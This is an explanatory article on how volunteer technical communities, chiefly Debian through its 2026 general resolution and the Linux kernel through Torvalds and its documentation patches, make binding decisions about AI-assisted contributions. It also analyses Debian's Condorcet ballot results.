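# How volunteer-governed technical communities make binding decisions about AI

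## Where binding authority comes from in a volunteer project

Volunteer-governed technical communities build software, reference works or technical standards and set their own rules for doing so. Debian's members assemble a free operating system, and Linux kernel developers write the core software that shares a computer's hardware among running programs. Wikipedia's editors write an encyclopedia, Python's core developers maintain a programming language, and the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write standards for the internet. Employers pay many participants for their time, but no employer runs any of these communities.

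In the 2020s all of them had to decide how to deal with generative AI, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and code. Debian put the matter to a vote of its members in August 2026, a month after Linus Torvalds, the Linux kernel's chief maintainer, had ruled on it in a message to a mailing list. A volunteer project can't tell its contributors which tools to use the way a company can tell its staff, and anyone who dislikes a decision can stop contributing. Decisions still take effect because some people control what goes into the shared work.

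### How work gets into a project

A contributor is anyone who sends in a change, a bug report or a translation. A maintainer has the right to accept or reject changes to part of the project. In most software projects, only maintainers can merge a change, which means copying it into the official version. On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can publish an edit immediately, and it is accepted if other editors leave it in place.

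Few projects write any of this down. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, searched 8,000 popular GitHub repositories for files with "governance" in the name. They found 72, less than 1%, though the search missed projects that publish their rules elsewhere. In the 54 files with usable content, "maintainer" covers quite different jobs. One project's maintainers mostly review code, while another's also sort bug reports, mentor newcomers and speak for the project in public. The developers of marimo, a programming tool, describe their maintainers as the "ultimate authority" on its direction.

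Most of the software in Debian comes from other people, and Debian's developers package it so that it installs and updates cleanly alongside everything else. The Debian Handbook calls the author of the original work "upstream", and developers also use the word for the original project. Debian sends its improvements upstream but has no say in how upstream projects work, so a Debian rule on AI can easily cover packaging and Debian's own tools but little else. Ian Jackson, a developer who wanted Debian to reject LLMs as far as practical, conceded in his 2026 ballot text that a complete ban was impractical for this reason.

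All this work carries a free licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Anyone may therefore fork a project, which means taking a copy and continuing it separately with other people in charge. Karl Fogel, in *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of a handbook on running free software projects, argues that the possibility of a fork matters much more than actual forks, which are very rare. Because a fork is usually bad for everyone, people become more willing to compromise as the threat grows more serious. Fogel concludes that free software has no true dictators, since a leader whose contributors could leave with a copy of the whole project would govern cautiously, and leads only because others choose to follow. His argument works well for leaders who upset many people at once. The threat of a fork protects a lone dissenter much less, because that person would have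 the code but no colleagues to work with.

### What makes a decision binding

A decision is binding if the people who control what a project accepts will apply it even to members who disagreed with it. Debian's constitution, last revised in March 2022, sets out the bargain behind this authority. Nobody has to do any work for the project, and developers may decline even assigned tasks, but they must not "actively work against" the rules and the decisions properly made under them (Debian, 2022).

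The sanctions fit that bargain. Each developer decides about their own work, but the Technical Committee, a body of up to eight developers, can overrule a developer by a three-to-one majority and settle who should maintain a disputed package. Delegates of the elected Project Leader decide whom to admit or expel as a developer. None of them can make a volunteer write code, but they can change what Debian ships and who helps make it.

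The Linux kernel has a simpler requirement. Contributors end the explanation of each patch (a proposed change) with a line that starts "Signed-off-by", which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement of their right to submit the work. In *Sign your work*, the kernel's own account of the rule, the line means that "you wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on". The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports Linux development, states on the page of one of its kernel projects that code without a proper sign-off cannot enter the mainline, the official version. The kernel's developers applied this existing requirement to AI coding tools. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add the sign-off, since only humans can legally certify the statement, and the human who signs off is responsible for reviewing the code.

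Projects with less formal rules rely on the same power. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies of open source projects and organisations and counted 188 measures in them against low-quality AI submissions. Closing the submission without much discussion accounted for 48.4% of the measures, banning or blocking the sender for 20.8%, and barring fully autonomous agents for 13.8%. All three keep something or someone out, unlike public shaming of offenders, which some projects also use.

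Communities also issue texts and keep habits that lack this force. A position statement records what the members think and leaves everyone free to act as before. A guideline advises people how to do the work, and a maintainer with a good reason can depart from it. A custom is a habit that nobody formally adopted. Customs can become rules without anyone quite deciding that they should, and some kernel developers anticipated this in 2025. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that the developer Sasha Levin held that the kernel already accepted AI-generated patches on the same terms as any others, and proposed adding configuration files for coding assistants. Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes objected that merging those files before anyone had written a policy would amount to officially welcoming such patches.

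A document's title is a poor guide to its force. The kernel's text on AI assistants is presented as guidance, but a patch without a human sign-off is not accepted. Debian's developers adopted their 2026 text on generative AI in a formal vote open to all of them, but it is a position statement, which the constitution provides for separately. It neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI, and only encourages contributors to disclose their use of it. A more useful test is what happens when someone who opposed the decision submits work that ignores it. A Debian contributor who doesn't disclose using an LLM breaks no new rule, though a maintainer can still reject the work under Debian's older licensing and quality requirements.

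### Three different questions about AI

Most of the public argument has been about whether contributors may submit AI-assisted work, meaning work produced wholly or partly with a generative AI tool. A project has the most control over this question because its own maintainers must approve the work. Of the policies Hora and colleagues classified, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement and 48.8% require disclosure. The rules are new. Of 92 files devoted solely to AI policy, projects created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026. Hora and colleagues found a policy in only 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories, about 12%, so contributors to a typical project still have only custom to guide them.

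A community may also have to decide whether an AI model itself counts as free software. Many developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Some of these open-weight models come without the data or programs used to produce them, and a user may need both to understand or rebuild the model. In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed a *General Resolution* (2025) that such models do not meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, the project's test of what counts as free, even when their licence does. Eight developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it before a vote. Here too the project decides what to accept, but it is difficult to agree on how the test applies to something that is neither ordinary program code nor ordinary data.

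A community has much less power over the terms on which AI companies use its work. The companies collect its web pages and code without needing a maintainer's approval. Members can write licence terms, block crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), or try to agree on a standard signal that crawlers should respect. None of these decisions binds a company the way a rule about patches binds a contributor, because the company is not asking the community to accept anything.

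The objections to AI apply to all three questions. On copyright, nobody is sure who owns an LLM's output or whether it carries obligations from the code in the training data, and kernel developers worry about lawsuits if somebody later claims ownership of code they have merged. On quality, Matthias Geiger, who proposed a ban in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), argued that packaging practice has changed over the years and that a model will mix old and new conventions into something unfit to upload. Such mistakes take up reviewers' time, and some kernel maintainers expected to question submitters who could not explain their own patches. Others object to the AI industry. In a reply on the Debian mailing list, a participant who signed as Matthew accused AI companies of ignoring websites' long-standing requests to crawlers and damaging the sites they scrape. Holger Levsen centred another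 ballot option on the climate and called the harm from LLM use a "deal-breaker".

Despite these objections, the tools worked well enough by 2026 for many maintainers to use them daily. Hora and colleagues cite estimates from early that year that put adoption of coding agents (AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks) at close to 30% on GitHub overall and 76% in new projects. Torvalds called AI "clearly" useful and added that this may not have been so clear even a year earlier, according to Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue*. He also acknowledged that it could be painful for maintainers, whose workload it increases. A ban in 2026 therefore meant asking colleagues to give up tools they relied on, so it mattered more who had the right to impose one.

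### Five ways to decide

The five communities give that right to different people. In the table, "appeal" means any recognised way to challenge a decision from inside the community.

| Community | Who decides | By what rule | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | All developers, in a formal vote called a general resolution | Ranked ballot. An option must first beat "None of the above", by three to one if it changes a founding document; the option that beats every other one-to-one then wins | Developers can propose another resolution; the Project Secretary rules on disputes about the constitution |
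| Linux kernel | Linus Torvalds, above the maintainers of each part | His own judgement, after discussion on mailing lists | Nobody, formally; a dissenter can persuade him, fork or leave |
| Wikipedia | Editors who join an advertised discussion, the "request for comment" | Consensus, which an uninvolved editor judges by weighing the arguments | Any editor can ask others to review that judgement |
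| Python | A steering council of five, whom the core developers elect | Majority vote of the council, which prefers consensus | Core developers can remove the council by a two-thirds vote |
| IETF | A working group, whose chairs judge its view; a steering group approves publication | "Rough consensus": the group has answered every objection, though not satisfied every objector | Any participant, to the chairs and then to higher bodies |

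The IETF's decisions are binding in a looser sense than those of the other communities. Its procedures determine what it publishes as a standard, but software makers choose whether to follow that standard.

Debian's arrangements, the most elaborate of the five, grew out of a failure of leadership. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) traced the project's first 13 years through 48 interviews and 17,317 mailing-list messages. Debian's founder had the final say until he left in 1996 and passed the lead to a trusted lieutenant. Members resisted when the new leader began to call himself "president" and launched a series of projects to manage Debian's growth. He later recalled that a leader had to go where people would follow, or they "would just walk off". Members eventually asked him to withdraw from the project's first election. His successor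 led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified.

The constitution created an elected leader but limited the office. The leader should follow the developers' consensus, has no more say over the code than any other developer, can be removed by a general resolution, and shares power with the Technical Committee. Members still did not want a passive leader. No candidate who promised a hands-off approach won an election between 1999 and 2006, and from 2003 the winners talked about motivating and organising volunteers. O'Mahony and Ferraro also modelled who belonged to the wider leadership team in 2003, using data on 815 developers. Other factors being equal, developers who maintained more packages had lower odds of membership, while those who had widely used packages or had met more fellow developers in person had higher odds. Only about eight people sat on that team, so the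 direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

O'Mahony and Ferraro described their study only as proof that such a system can exist, since it covers one community, chosen because its leadership had changed hands. They pointed out that Linux and Wikipedia still had strong founders and had not been through such a change, and suggested that founder-led projects might face similar choices later. Python faced them in 2018, when its founder, Guido van Rossum, gave up the final say and the core developers chose to elect a council. Torvalds still has the final say over Linux.

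## A vote of all members: Debian's ballot on AI contributions

Debian's developers can use a general resolution to overrule the Project Leader, change the constitution or publish a statement of the project's position. In August 2026 they used one to decide how contributors may use generative AI. They chose among eight texts, and the winner neither banned nor endorsed AI. If the only proposal had been to keep AI output out of Debian's own work, the same voters might well have passed it.

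Under Debian's constitution, developers are volunteers who agree to further the project's aims and maintain packages or do other work that the Project Leader's Delegates consider worthwhile. A person can therefore send in patches for years without having a vote. Debian had 1,045 developers at the time of the vote.

### From draft to ballot

Any developer may propose a resolution, but it goes forward only if enough others second it. The constitution sets the number at five, or at half the square root of the number of developers if that is smaller. Debian has more than 100 developers, which puts the second figure above five, so five seconders are enough. The Project Leader and the Technical Committee can propose resolutions without seconders.

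The draft becomes the first option on the ballot, alongside the default option, "None of the above". Discussion then lasts two to three weeks, during which any developer with five seconders can add a rival text. Each addition or amendment moves the deadline to a week after the change, within those limits, to give others time to respond. The Project Leader can raise or lower the limits by up to a week. Proposers may amend their own texts unless one of their seconders objects within 24 hours.

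Nobody edits the competing texts for consistency. The Project Secretary, who runs the vote, decides only the order of the options and their short titles. A Hacker News commenter explained that the wording of the 2026 options varied so much because each group writes the best expression of its own position, and the choice of terms can be part of the disagreement.

Developers vote by email, normally over two weeks. The Secretary reveals no running totals and publishes every ballot after the vote, without the voter's name. According to the call for votes, which another Hacker News commenter quoted, each voter receives a secret code for finding their own ballot in the published list. This lets voters check the count, but it would also let them prove to others how they voted. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Raphaël Hertzog, a developer since 1998, was glad of the secrecy (Hertzog,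 2026). He had friends on every side and had hesitated twice before sharing an opinion. Secrecy also protects developers whose employers have a stake in the result.

### How the Secretary counts the ballots

Voters rank the options. They may rank some equally, and any they leave out tie for last place. Hertzog, for example, put options 2 and 4, which accepted AI-assisted work, first, then 6 and 8, which discouraged it, then 5, the eventual winner. Below these he ranked the default, "None of the above", followed by the three options he read as forbidding LLM use. Ranking an option above the default means the voter finds it acceptable. Hertzog's ballot therefore counted against option 5 in its contests with 2, 4, 6 and 8, and for it in the rest.

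The count has four steps:

1. The Secretary drops any option that fewer than 3Q voters ranked above the default. This is the quorum, and it applies to each option separately.
2. The Secretary drops any option that does not beat the default. Normally a simple majority is enough, but an option that changes one of Debian's two Foundation Documents, the Social Contract and the Free Software Guidelines, needs three votes for every one against.
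3. The Secretary compares the remaining options in pairs. One option defeats another if more voters ranked it higher, and voters who ranked the two equally do not count.
4. The Secretary works out the Schwartz set, the group of options from which the winner must come. An option is left out of the set if some rival defeats it, directly or through a chain of defeats, and it has no such chain back to that rival.

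An option that defeats every other is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Schwartz set. When the set has several members, the preferences usually form a cycle. Suppose 100 people vote and A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 52 to 48. All three options are in the set. The Secretary then discards the weakest defeat, the one with the fewest votes on its winning side, which is C's over A. No option now beats A, so A wins. If several options remain with no defeats between them, the Project Leader chooses among them.

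### Two years of debate

Debian's developers argued about AI-generated contributions in 2024 without reaching a decision. According to *debian project 202504 summary*, a digest of the discussion, Stefano Zacchiroli suggested following scientific journals, which let authors use AI to improve a text but not to create it, and require them to disclose its use. Mo Zhou preferred a simple rule that whoever uses AI is responsible for its mistakes. Tiago Bortoletto Vaz concluded that the project was far from consensus and that each team should apply its own criteria.

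In 2025 Zhou proposed and withdrew a resolution on whether AI models count as free software. Lucas Nussbaum, a former Project Leader, returned to the separate question of AI contributions in February 2026. His draft in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* would have allowed AI-assisted work on seven conditions, including that contributors understand what they submit, disclose substantial AI output and keep confidential material away from AI tools. Nussbaum had used AI to improve the draft, and noted that an AI tool had suggested the confidentiality condition.

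Nussbaum hoped that developers could agree to disagree about AI in general and work out how to cooperate anyway. Pierre-Elliott Bécue objected on the Debian mailing list that opening a resolution thread so quickly did not suggest that the discussion would be peaceful, or as slow as Debian might need. Debian's voting list archive (Debian, 2026) holds 67 messages for that month, all from this debate. Part of the debate was about what the resolution should cover. Nussbaum (2026) doubted that it would help to treat proprietary AI services differently from open-weight models that people can run themselves, and pointed out that other projects with similar policies had not done so. In a March exchange on The Mail Archive (2026), Nussbaum explained that the draft dealt with direct contributions "because that's what was attacked". Another participant replied that, beyond those, Debian could only set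 upstream projects a good example or refuse to package their software.

The February draft never reached a vote. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Matthias Geiger, together with Jesse Rhodes, proposed a ban on 22 July. Two days later Nussbaum submitted a revised version of the February text as a rival proposal. It asked for disclosure in more cases and narrowed the rule on confidential material to tools that send data to untrusted providers. Six more options followed. The discussion ran the full three weeks, from 23 July to 13 August, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August.

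### The eight options

| No. | Title on the ballot | Proposer | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban LLM contributions from Debian via Social Contract | Matthias Geiger | Forbid direct contributions written with any AI assistance, by adding a clause to the Social Contract |
| 2 | Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Lucas Nussbaum | Allow them if contributors take full responsibility, check licences and disclose significant AI use |
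| 3 | Reject LLMs as far as practical, update Code of Conduct | Ian Jackson | Ask everyone to avoid LLMs; require disclosure and human-written messages, with disciplinary action for violations |
| 4 | Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | Decline to endorse AI but accept its use, with the submitter responsible and AI-assisted work marked |
| 5 | Responsible Use of Generative AI | Marc Haber | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI; encourage disclosure |
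| 6 | A cautious approach to generative AI | Tobias Frost | Encourage contributors to avoid AI; confirm that maintainers may refuse AI-assisted work |
| 7 | Debian is created by humans | Gard Spreemann | Bar AI output from direct contributions but allow AI for research, analysis and criticism |
| 8 | Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Holger Levsen | Condemn LLM use on environmental grounds and encourage contributors to avoid it, without forbidding it |

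Options 1 and 7 look alike but treat a common case differently. A developer who asks an LLM to find a bug and then writes the fix by hand would have broken Geiger's rule but not Spreemann's. Spreemann argued that AI saves the contributor time but leaves reviewers and other volunteers with extra checking, and expected that imbalance to gradually weaken trust between them.

Haber's text starts from the view that responsible use of AI tools can save volunteers time. Contributors must meet the same standards as before, with generative AI "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules". They should understand, review and test AI output, and uploading it blindly is "inconsistent with Debian's established development practices". The text takes no position on copyright in AI output, but makes contributors responsible for not submitting material whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify.

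Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* highlights the provisions most likely to matter in practice. Contributors should not give third-party AI services confidential material, such as security bugs that Debian has not yet made public, without explicit authorisation. They should also seek agreement before submitting bulk changes, and a human should be answerable for any automated process. The article calls the confidentiality provision a prohibition, which is a little strong because the text only sets out what contributors "should ensure". It correctly notes that reviewers gained no new information, and they still judge a change by reading it, as they did a year earlier.

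The winning text also allows Debian's position to evolve without another general resolution. Haber took that wording from Nussbaum's option, and it makes the decision easier to revise than a clause in the Social Contract would have been.

### What the numbers show

Of Debian's 1,045 developers, 425 voted, or 40.7% (Debian, 2026). That was a good turnout compared with the Project Leader election a few months earlier, when 33.4% voted, according to the historical figures released with that election's result (Debian, 2026). No leader election since 2021 had drawn more than 36%. The table of paired contests understates turnout because it leaves out ties. Its busiest contest, between option 6 and the default, had 409 votes, so the other 16 voters ranked those two equally or ranked neither.

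The quorum was three times half the square root of the number of developers. With 1,045 developers, that came to 48.49, so an option needed 49 people, less than 5% of all developers, to rank it above "None of the above". Even the least popular option was ranked above it by 144 people.

The majority test removed two options. Geiger's ban needed a 3-to-1 majority over the default, or 301 votes from the 401 people who expressed a preference, but it lost by 144 to 257. It would also have failed under a simple majority. Jackson's option needed only a simple majority and lost to the default by 176 to 230.

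Option 5 defeated every other option. It beat the default by 281 to 126. Its closest contest was against Nussbaum's option 2, which it beat by 203 to 148, with 74 voters having no preference between the two. The Schwartz set contained only option 5, so the Secretary did not need the rules for breaking a cycle.

Debian announces only a winner, but the paired contests give a complete order. The Secretary's list of defeats leaves out the two dropped options, which can be put back from the table. Among the nine choices there are 36 pairs, and in every one the choice higher in this list won:

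| Place | Choice | Result against the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option 5, Responsible Use of Generative AI | 203 to 148 |
| 2 | Option 2, Allow with conditions | 178 to 173 |
| 3 | Option 6, A cautious approach | 189 to 164 |
| 4 | Option 4, Accept for Debian specific work | 228 to 164 |
| 5 | Option 8, Avoid the use of LLM | 179 to 148 |
| 6 | Option 7, Debian is created by humans | 213 to 192 |
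| 7 | None of the above | 230 to 176 |
| 8 | Option 3, Reject as far as practical | 213 to 88 |
| 9 | Option 1, Ban via Social Contract | |

Second place was much less secure than first. If three voters had moved option 6 above option 2, the two would have swapped places. The swap would have mattered because one option allows AI use and the other discourages it.

A different counting method can produce a different winner from the same ballots. Electorama, a website that applies several counting methods to ranked ballots, recounted Debian's 2021 vote on Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation. Issuing no public statement won under most methods, but a call for Stallman's resignation won under approval voting, which counts how many people find each option acceptable. The 2026 result is less sensitive to the counting method. If everyone who ranked an option above the default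 is counted as approving of it, Haber's text, option 5, still wins, though by only five approvals. It gets 281, compared with 276 for option 6 and 267 for option 2.

### The ban that would have passed alone

Spreemann's "Debian is created by humans" beat the default by 213 votes to 192. It needed only a simple majority and had more than four times the quorum. If it had been the only proposal on the ballot and voters' preferences had been the same, it would have become Debian's rule. But it lost to Haber's text by 139 votes to 251.

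The two results are consistent because voters could accept both texts and still prefer one. Of the 425 voters, 281 ranked Haber's text above the default and 213 ranked Spreemann's above it, so at least 69 (281 + 213 − 425) accepted both and would have voted yes to either text on its own.

It is less clear what voters meant by "None of the above", the default option. Hertzog described option 5 as basically the status quo. If most voters had agreed, and had also taken the default to mean leaving things as they were, Spreemann's option should have done about equally well against both. But 74 fewer people preferred it to option 5 than preferred it to the default. This gap suggests that many voters wanted Debian to take some position and saw "None of the above" as a failure to decide, though I would not base a forecast on that reading.

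A real yes-or-no vote might have gone differently for that reason. Some of those people would probably have read "no" as leaving AI use alone, and voted no. The proposal would have failed if eleven voters had changed sides. Tactical voting could have had the opposite effect. A developer who found Spreemann's rule acceptable but preferred something else had a reason to rank it below the default to help eliminate it, so fewer than 192 voters may have actually opposed it.

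Six of the eight options beat the default, so given these preferences, each would have passed if it had been the only proposal on the ballot. The six include one that allows AI use on conditions, one that condemns it for its effect on the climate, and one that bans AI output altogether.

### Who writes the ballot

A committee that drafts a single yes-or-no question has a great deal of power over the answer. Debian spreads that power widely, because six people, a proposer and five seconders, can add an option to the ballot. Anyone worried that Spreemann's text would pass could offer voters an alternative they preferred, and several people did. Haber's option won. If each winner were removed in turn, the next winners would be Nussbaum's option, Frost's, Bécue's and then Levsen's, which forbids nothing. Spreemann's rule would win only if all five were missing.

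The extra options also mattered in the other direction. If the ballot had included only the first two texts, Nussbaum's would have beaten Geiger's by 273 to 111, and Debian would now expect contributors to disclose significant AI use. Haber's option made disclosure voluntary.

Developers seem to have understood that they could second a text to help put it on the ballot without supporting it. Debian's published list of seconds shows that Bécue, who proposed accepting AI contributions, seconded Geiger's ban. Nussbaum seconded both Haber's and Frost's options, which competed with Nussbaum's own. The number of seconds was a poor guide to the result. Levsen's climate option had the most, with 17, including one from the newly elected Project Leader, Sruthi Chandran, but it finished fifth.

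This arrangement relies on people proposing alternatives. On Debian's voting list in February 2025, a developer advised someone drafting a proposal to write only the option they wanted and leave the alternatives to others. A few months later, Zhou's proposal on AI models attracted too few alternatives. Zhou withdrew it on the Debian mailing list, worried that opponents had had too little time to prepare and that the lack of other options would make the result "less convincing".

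The 2026 ballot had the opposite problem. In anarc.at's *A more nuanced view of LLMs* (2026), a developer who goes by Anarcat called the vote a failure to frame the debate, with many duplicates among the eight options. Wouter Verhelst, another developer, described the ballot as "convoluted and complicated" in grep.be's *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026) and could not see why options 2 and 4 had not been merged. If each voter had picked only one option, the duplicates could have changed the winner by splitting the support for similar texts. Debian's count avoids this because an option that defeats every rival wins however many rivals there are. Voters still have to read and compare all the options, though. Someone published a chart for them, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), with a warning that an AI tool had helped to generate it and that it might contain errors.

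Members could vote only on the options proposed, and none of these would have refused upstream code written with LLMs. Anarcat was struck by this and took it as a sign that developers already thought it impossible to build Debian without such code. That is plausible, given that the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted patches, but the vote can't confirm it.

Proposers also choose how large a majority their text needs. Geiger proposed adding the ban to the Social Contract, which required a three-to-one majority. Spreemann proposed a narrower ban as an ordinary resolution, which needed a simple majority. Verhelst thought the Social Contract was probably the best place for a ban because it is hard to change back, and noted that Jackson had an easier route through the Code of Conduct. Geiger's and Jackson's proposals both lost to the default option, and Spreemann's was the only version of a ban that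 a majority preferred to the default.

### After the vote

Despite winning, Haber regretted the loss of contributors, which either outcome would have caused, in a message that Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quoted. Haber thought it was too early for a final decision and suggested returning to the subject in about two years. The message ended, "Let this mess of a GR be a warning for our future selves." Another developer wanted the next discussion to separate LLMs that people run on their own machines from those that companies run for them, a distinction Nussbaum had set aside in February.

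Nussbaum regretted that the winning text did not acknowledge concerns about the environment, copyright and the scraping of websites, and wrote that Debian had work to do to accommodate a "very large minority" who would have preferred to ban or discourage AI. The hostile blog post *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026) quotes Nussbaum's estimates of the minority's size. Among voters with a preference, 64% preferred the winner to the most popular ban, and 36% preferred the ban. Against the most popular text discouraging AI, the winner led 61% to 39%. Both splits match the official table if Nussbaum meant Levsen's option as the text discouraging AI. Frost's text also encourages contributors to avoid AI and finished two places above Levsen's, but it did slightly worse against the winner, with 130 votes (38%) to 210.

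At least one developer, Antoine Le Gonidec, resigned in protest, in a message that the same post reproduces. Le Gonidec had seconded all four of the options that banned AI or rejected it most firmly, and called the winner "the most pro-LLM of all options" and its neutrality a form of collaboration. Verhelst had read the same text as an attempt at a middle ground. Both readings have some support. Haber's option is the only one of the three permissive texts that leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary, and the comparison chart put its neutral stance at the permissive end. But unlike Nussbaum's option, it has no statement that Debian allows AI-assisted work.

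Joey Hess, who left Debian twelve years ago after eighteen years as a developer, wrote debhelper, a set of tools that shortened the repetitive build instructions in Debian packages. Hess worried on joeyh.name that developers who can have an LLM write such boilerplate will lose the incentive to get rid of it, or to reform the policies that require it.

Before the result came out, Hertzog asked that, if Debian allowed AI-assisted work, it also state that each maintainer or team may refuse such work in the parts of Debian they look after. Jackson's and Frost's options both included this guarantee, and Haber's does not. Maintainers can probably refuse anyway, because they decide about their own work, but a contributor who disagrees could take the dispute to the Technical Committee.

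## One maintainer's final say: AI rules in the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel can't force a vote or take a dispute to a technical committee, as Debian's developers can. The kernel has no membership roll, ballot or constitution, and Linus Torvalds, who started it in 1991, has the last word on every change. Yet other people wrote most of its AI rules, through patches to documentation files that developers argued over by email and at two yearly meetings. Torvalds openly used his authority once, in July 2026, on an AI question that the written rules had already answered.

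### How a patch reaches Torvalds

Kernel developers work by email. A contributor sends a patch with a changelog, an explanation that stays with the change in the project's permanent history. Several related patches come with a cover letter, an introductory message kept in the mailing-list archives but not in that history. Much of the later argument about AI depended on this distinction. A script lists the maintainers and mailing lists the contributor should write to. Anyone on a list can criticise the patch, and developers who have checked it and approve can reply with a "Reviewed-by" line with their name.

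Each kernel subsystem, such as networking or memory management, has its own maintainers. They collect the patches they accept in their own copies of the code, and at the start of each release cycle they ask Torvalds to pull those changes into the official version. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that version 7.3 had a record 18,533 changes by its seventh test release. No one person could review that many, so Torvalds has to trust the maintainers with nearly all of them. He can still refuse a maintainer's work or take a change that a maintainer rejected, and nobody in the project can overrule him.

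Two bodies give advice. The Maintainers Summit brings together about 30 invited developers once a year to discuss how the project works. The kernel community elects the ten members of the Technical Advisory Board, which links the community with the Linux Foundation. *Questions for the Technical Advisory Board* (Alden, 2026) reports that when the board took questions in public in December 2025, Dan Williams began by reminding the audience that it has no formal authority. He described it as a group of people who can be asked what "Linux" thinks and have a reasonable chance of finding an answer the community will be happy with. Another member, Ted Ts'o, said that election only recognises leadership that members have already shown through their work. The board meets for an hour a month and spends much of that time agreeing on answers before anyone needs them.

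### Why the rules are files

The kernel's rules for contributors are text files in the same repository as the code. To make a rule, somebody writes a patch to one of these files and sends it by the usual route, in which reviewers comment, the documentation maintainer applies it, and Torvalds pulls it. Each rule therefore has a named author, a date and a public record of who approved it. Anyone who thinks a rule has failed can send a patch that deletes it.

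Rules can also come with changes to the project's tools. Once the kernel had a tag for AI use, Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, updated the script that checks patches for formal mistakes so that it recognised the tag. The script warned about a tag in the wrong format but could not detect when a contributor had left the tag out.

This route gives the documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet, an awkward amount of power, because he can apply a patch that changes policy with the same few commands as one that fixes a spelling mistake. He also runs LWN.net, the news site that has published the most detailed accounts of the kernel's AI decisions, so those accounts come from someone who took part in the decisions. Readers can check much of what he wrote against the public mailing lists.

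### From a conference talk to a written rule

In June 2025 Sasha Levin told a conference that he had used an LLM to generate a kernel patch, which surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted it. Two proposals followed within weeks, as Corbet reported that August. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" line in every patch produced by a tool, even a long-accepted one such as Coccinelle, which rewrites code according to fixed patterns. Levin proposed configuration files for coding assistants and suggested recording the assistants' help with the kernel's existing "Co-developed-by" tag. David Hildenbrand thought a new tag such as "Assisted-by" would be more appropriate.

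Kees Cook opposed a ban on LLM-generated patches as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools without saying so, whatever the rule was. Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether generated code was legally clean. Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off already covers this, because the person who signs vouches for the patch. That argument became the core of the kernel's policy. It gives maintainers someone to hold responsible, but Corbet pointed out that submitters are no better placed than maintainers to judge the copyright status of LLM-generated code.

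Developers also disagreed about where disclosure should go. In *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), the thread on Gilbert's proposal, Konstantin Ryabitsev argued that details of the tool belonged in the cover letter, and he was open to a standard footer there that people could search for in the archives. Jakub Kicinski agreed that the information mattered only during review and thought that putting it in the changelog amounted to free advertising. Cook, Steve Rostedt and Laurent Pinchart saw a use for a permanent record in the changelog, because if a tool turned out to produce a certain kind of bug or a copyright problem, developers could find every patch it had touched. Corbet judged at the time that the consensus favoured the permanent record.

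Two documents came out of these arguments. The first was the Technical Advisory Board's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which board member Dave Hansen posted in successive drafts. The guidelines, now part of the kernel documentation, apply when any tool, whether or not it uses AI, produced a meaningful amount of a contribution. Spelling fixes, simple code completion and automatic reformatting don't count. A function written by a chatbot does, and so does a changelog that an AI tool wrote or that somebody translated from another language. Contributors should say in cover letters and changelogs which tools they used, for which parts, and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts.

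The guidelines leave the response to each maintainer, who may treat the patch like any other, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written work, or "reject it outright". A maintainer may also suggest a better prompt instead of commenting on the code. So the kernel, with one person at the top, has the written guarantee that Hertzog wanted from Debian.

In January 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes pressed for wording aimed at "AI slop" (careless machine-made patches). Torvalds replied that documentation would never solve that problem, because people who send slop don't label it. He wanted the documentation to treat AI as a tool and stay out of the wider fight over it. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* takes its title from his reply.

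The second document began at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025, where Levin pushed for a documented consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human had to be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

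The agreement was fairly limited. When the advisory board took questions a few days later, Levin said that AI was evolving too quickly for a firm policy, and Rostedt said most conversations had ended in favour of waiting to see. That same month Levin posted *[PATCH] README*, which gave guidance for AI tools and their users "per the consensus reached at the 2025 Maintainers Summit". This first version added 33 lines to the README, the repository's introductory file. Corbet suggested a separate file, so *[PATCH v2] docs* put the guidance in a new 59-line file and left a short pointer in the README so that coding assistants would find it. According to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, Torvalds pulled the documentation updates containing it on 10 February 2026, in time for version 7.0.

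The new file reserved the sign-off for humans and said that contributions made with AI help "should include" an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version.

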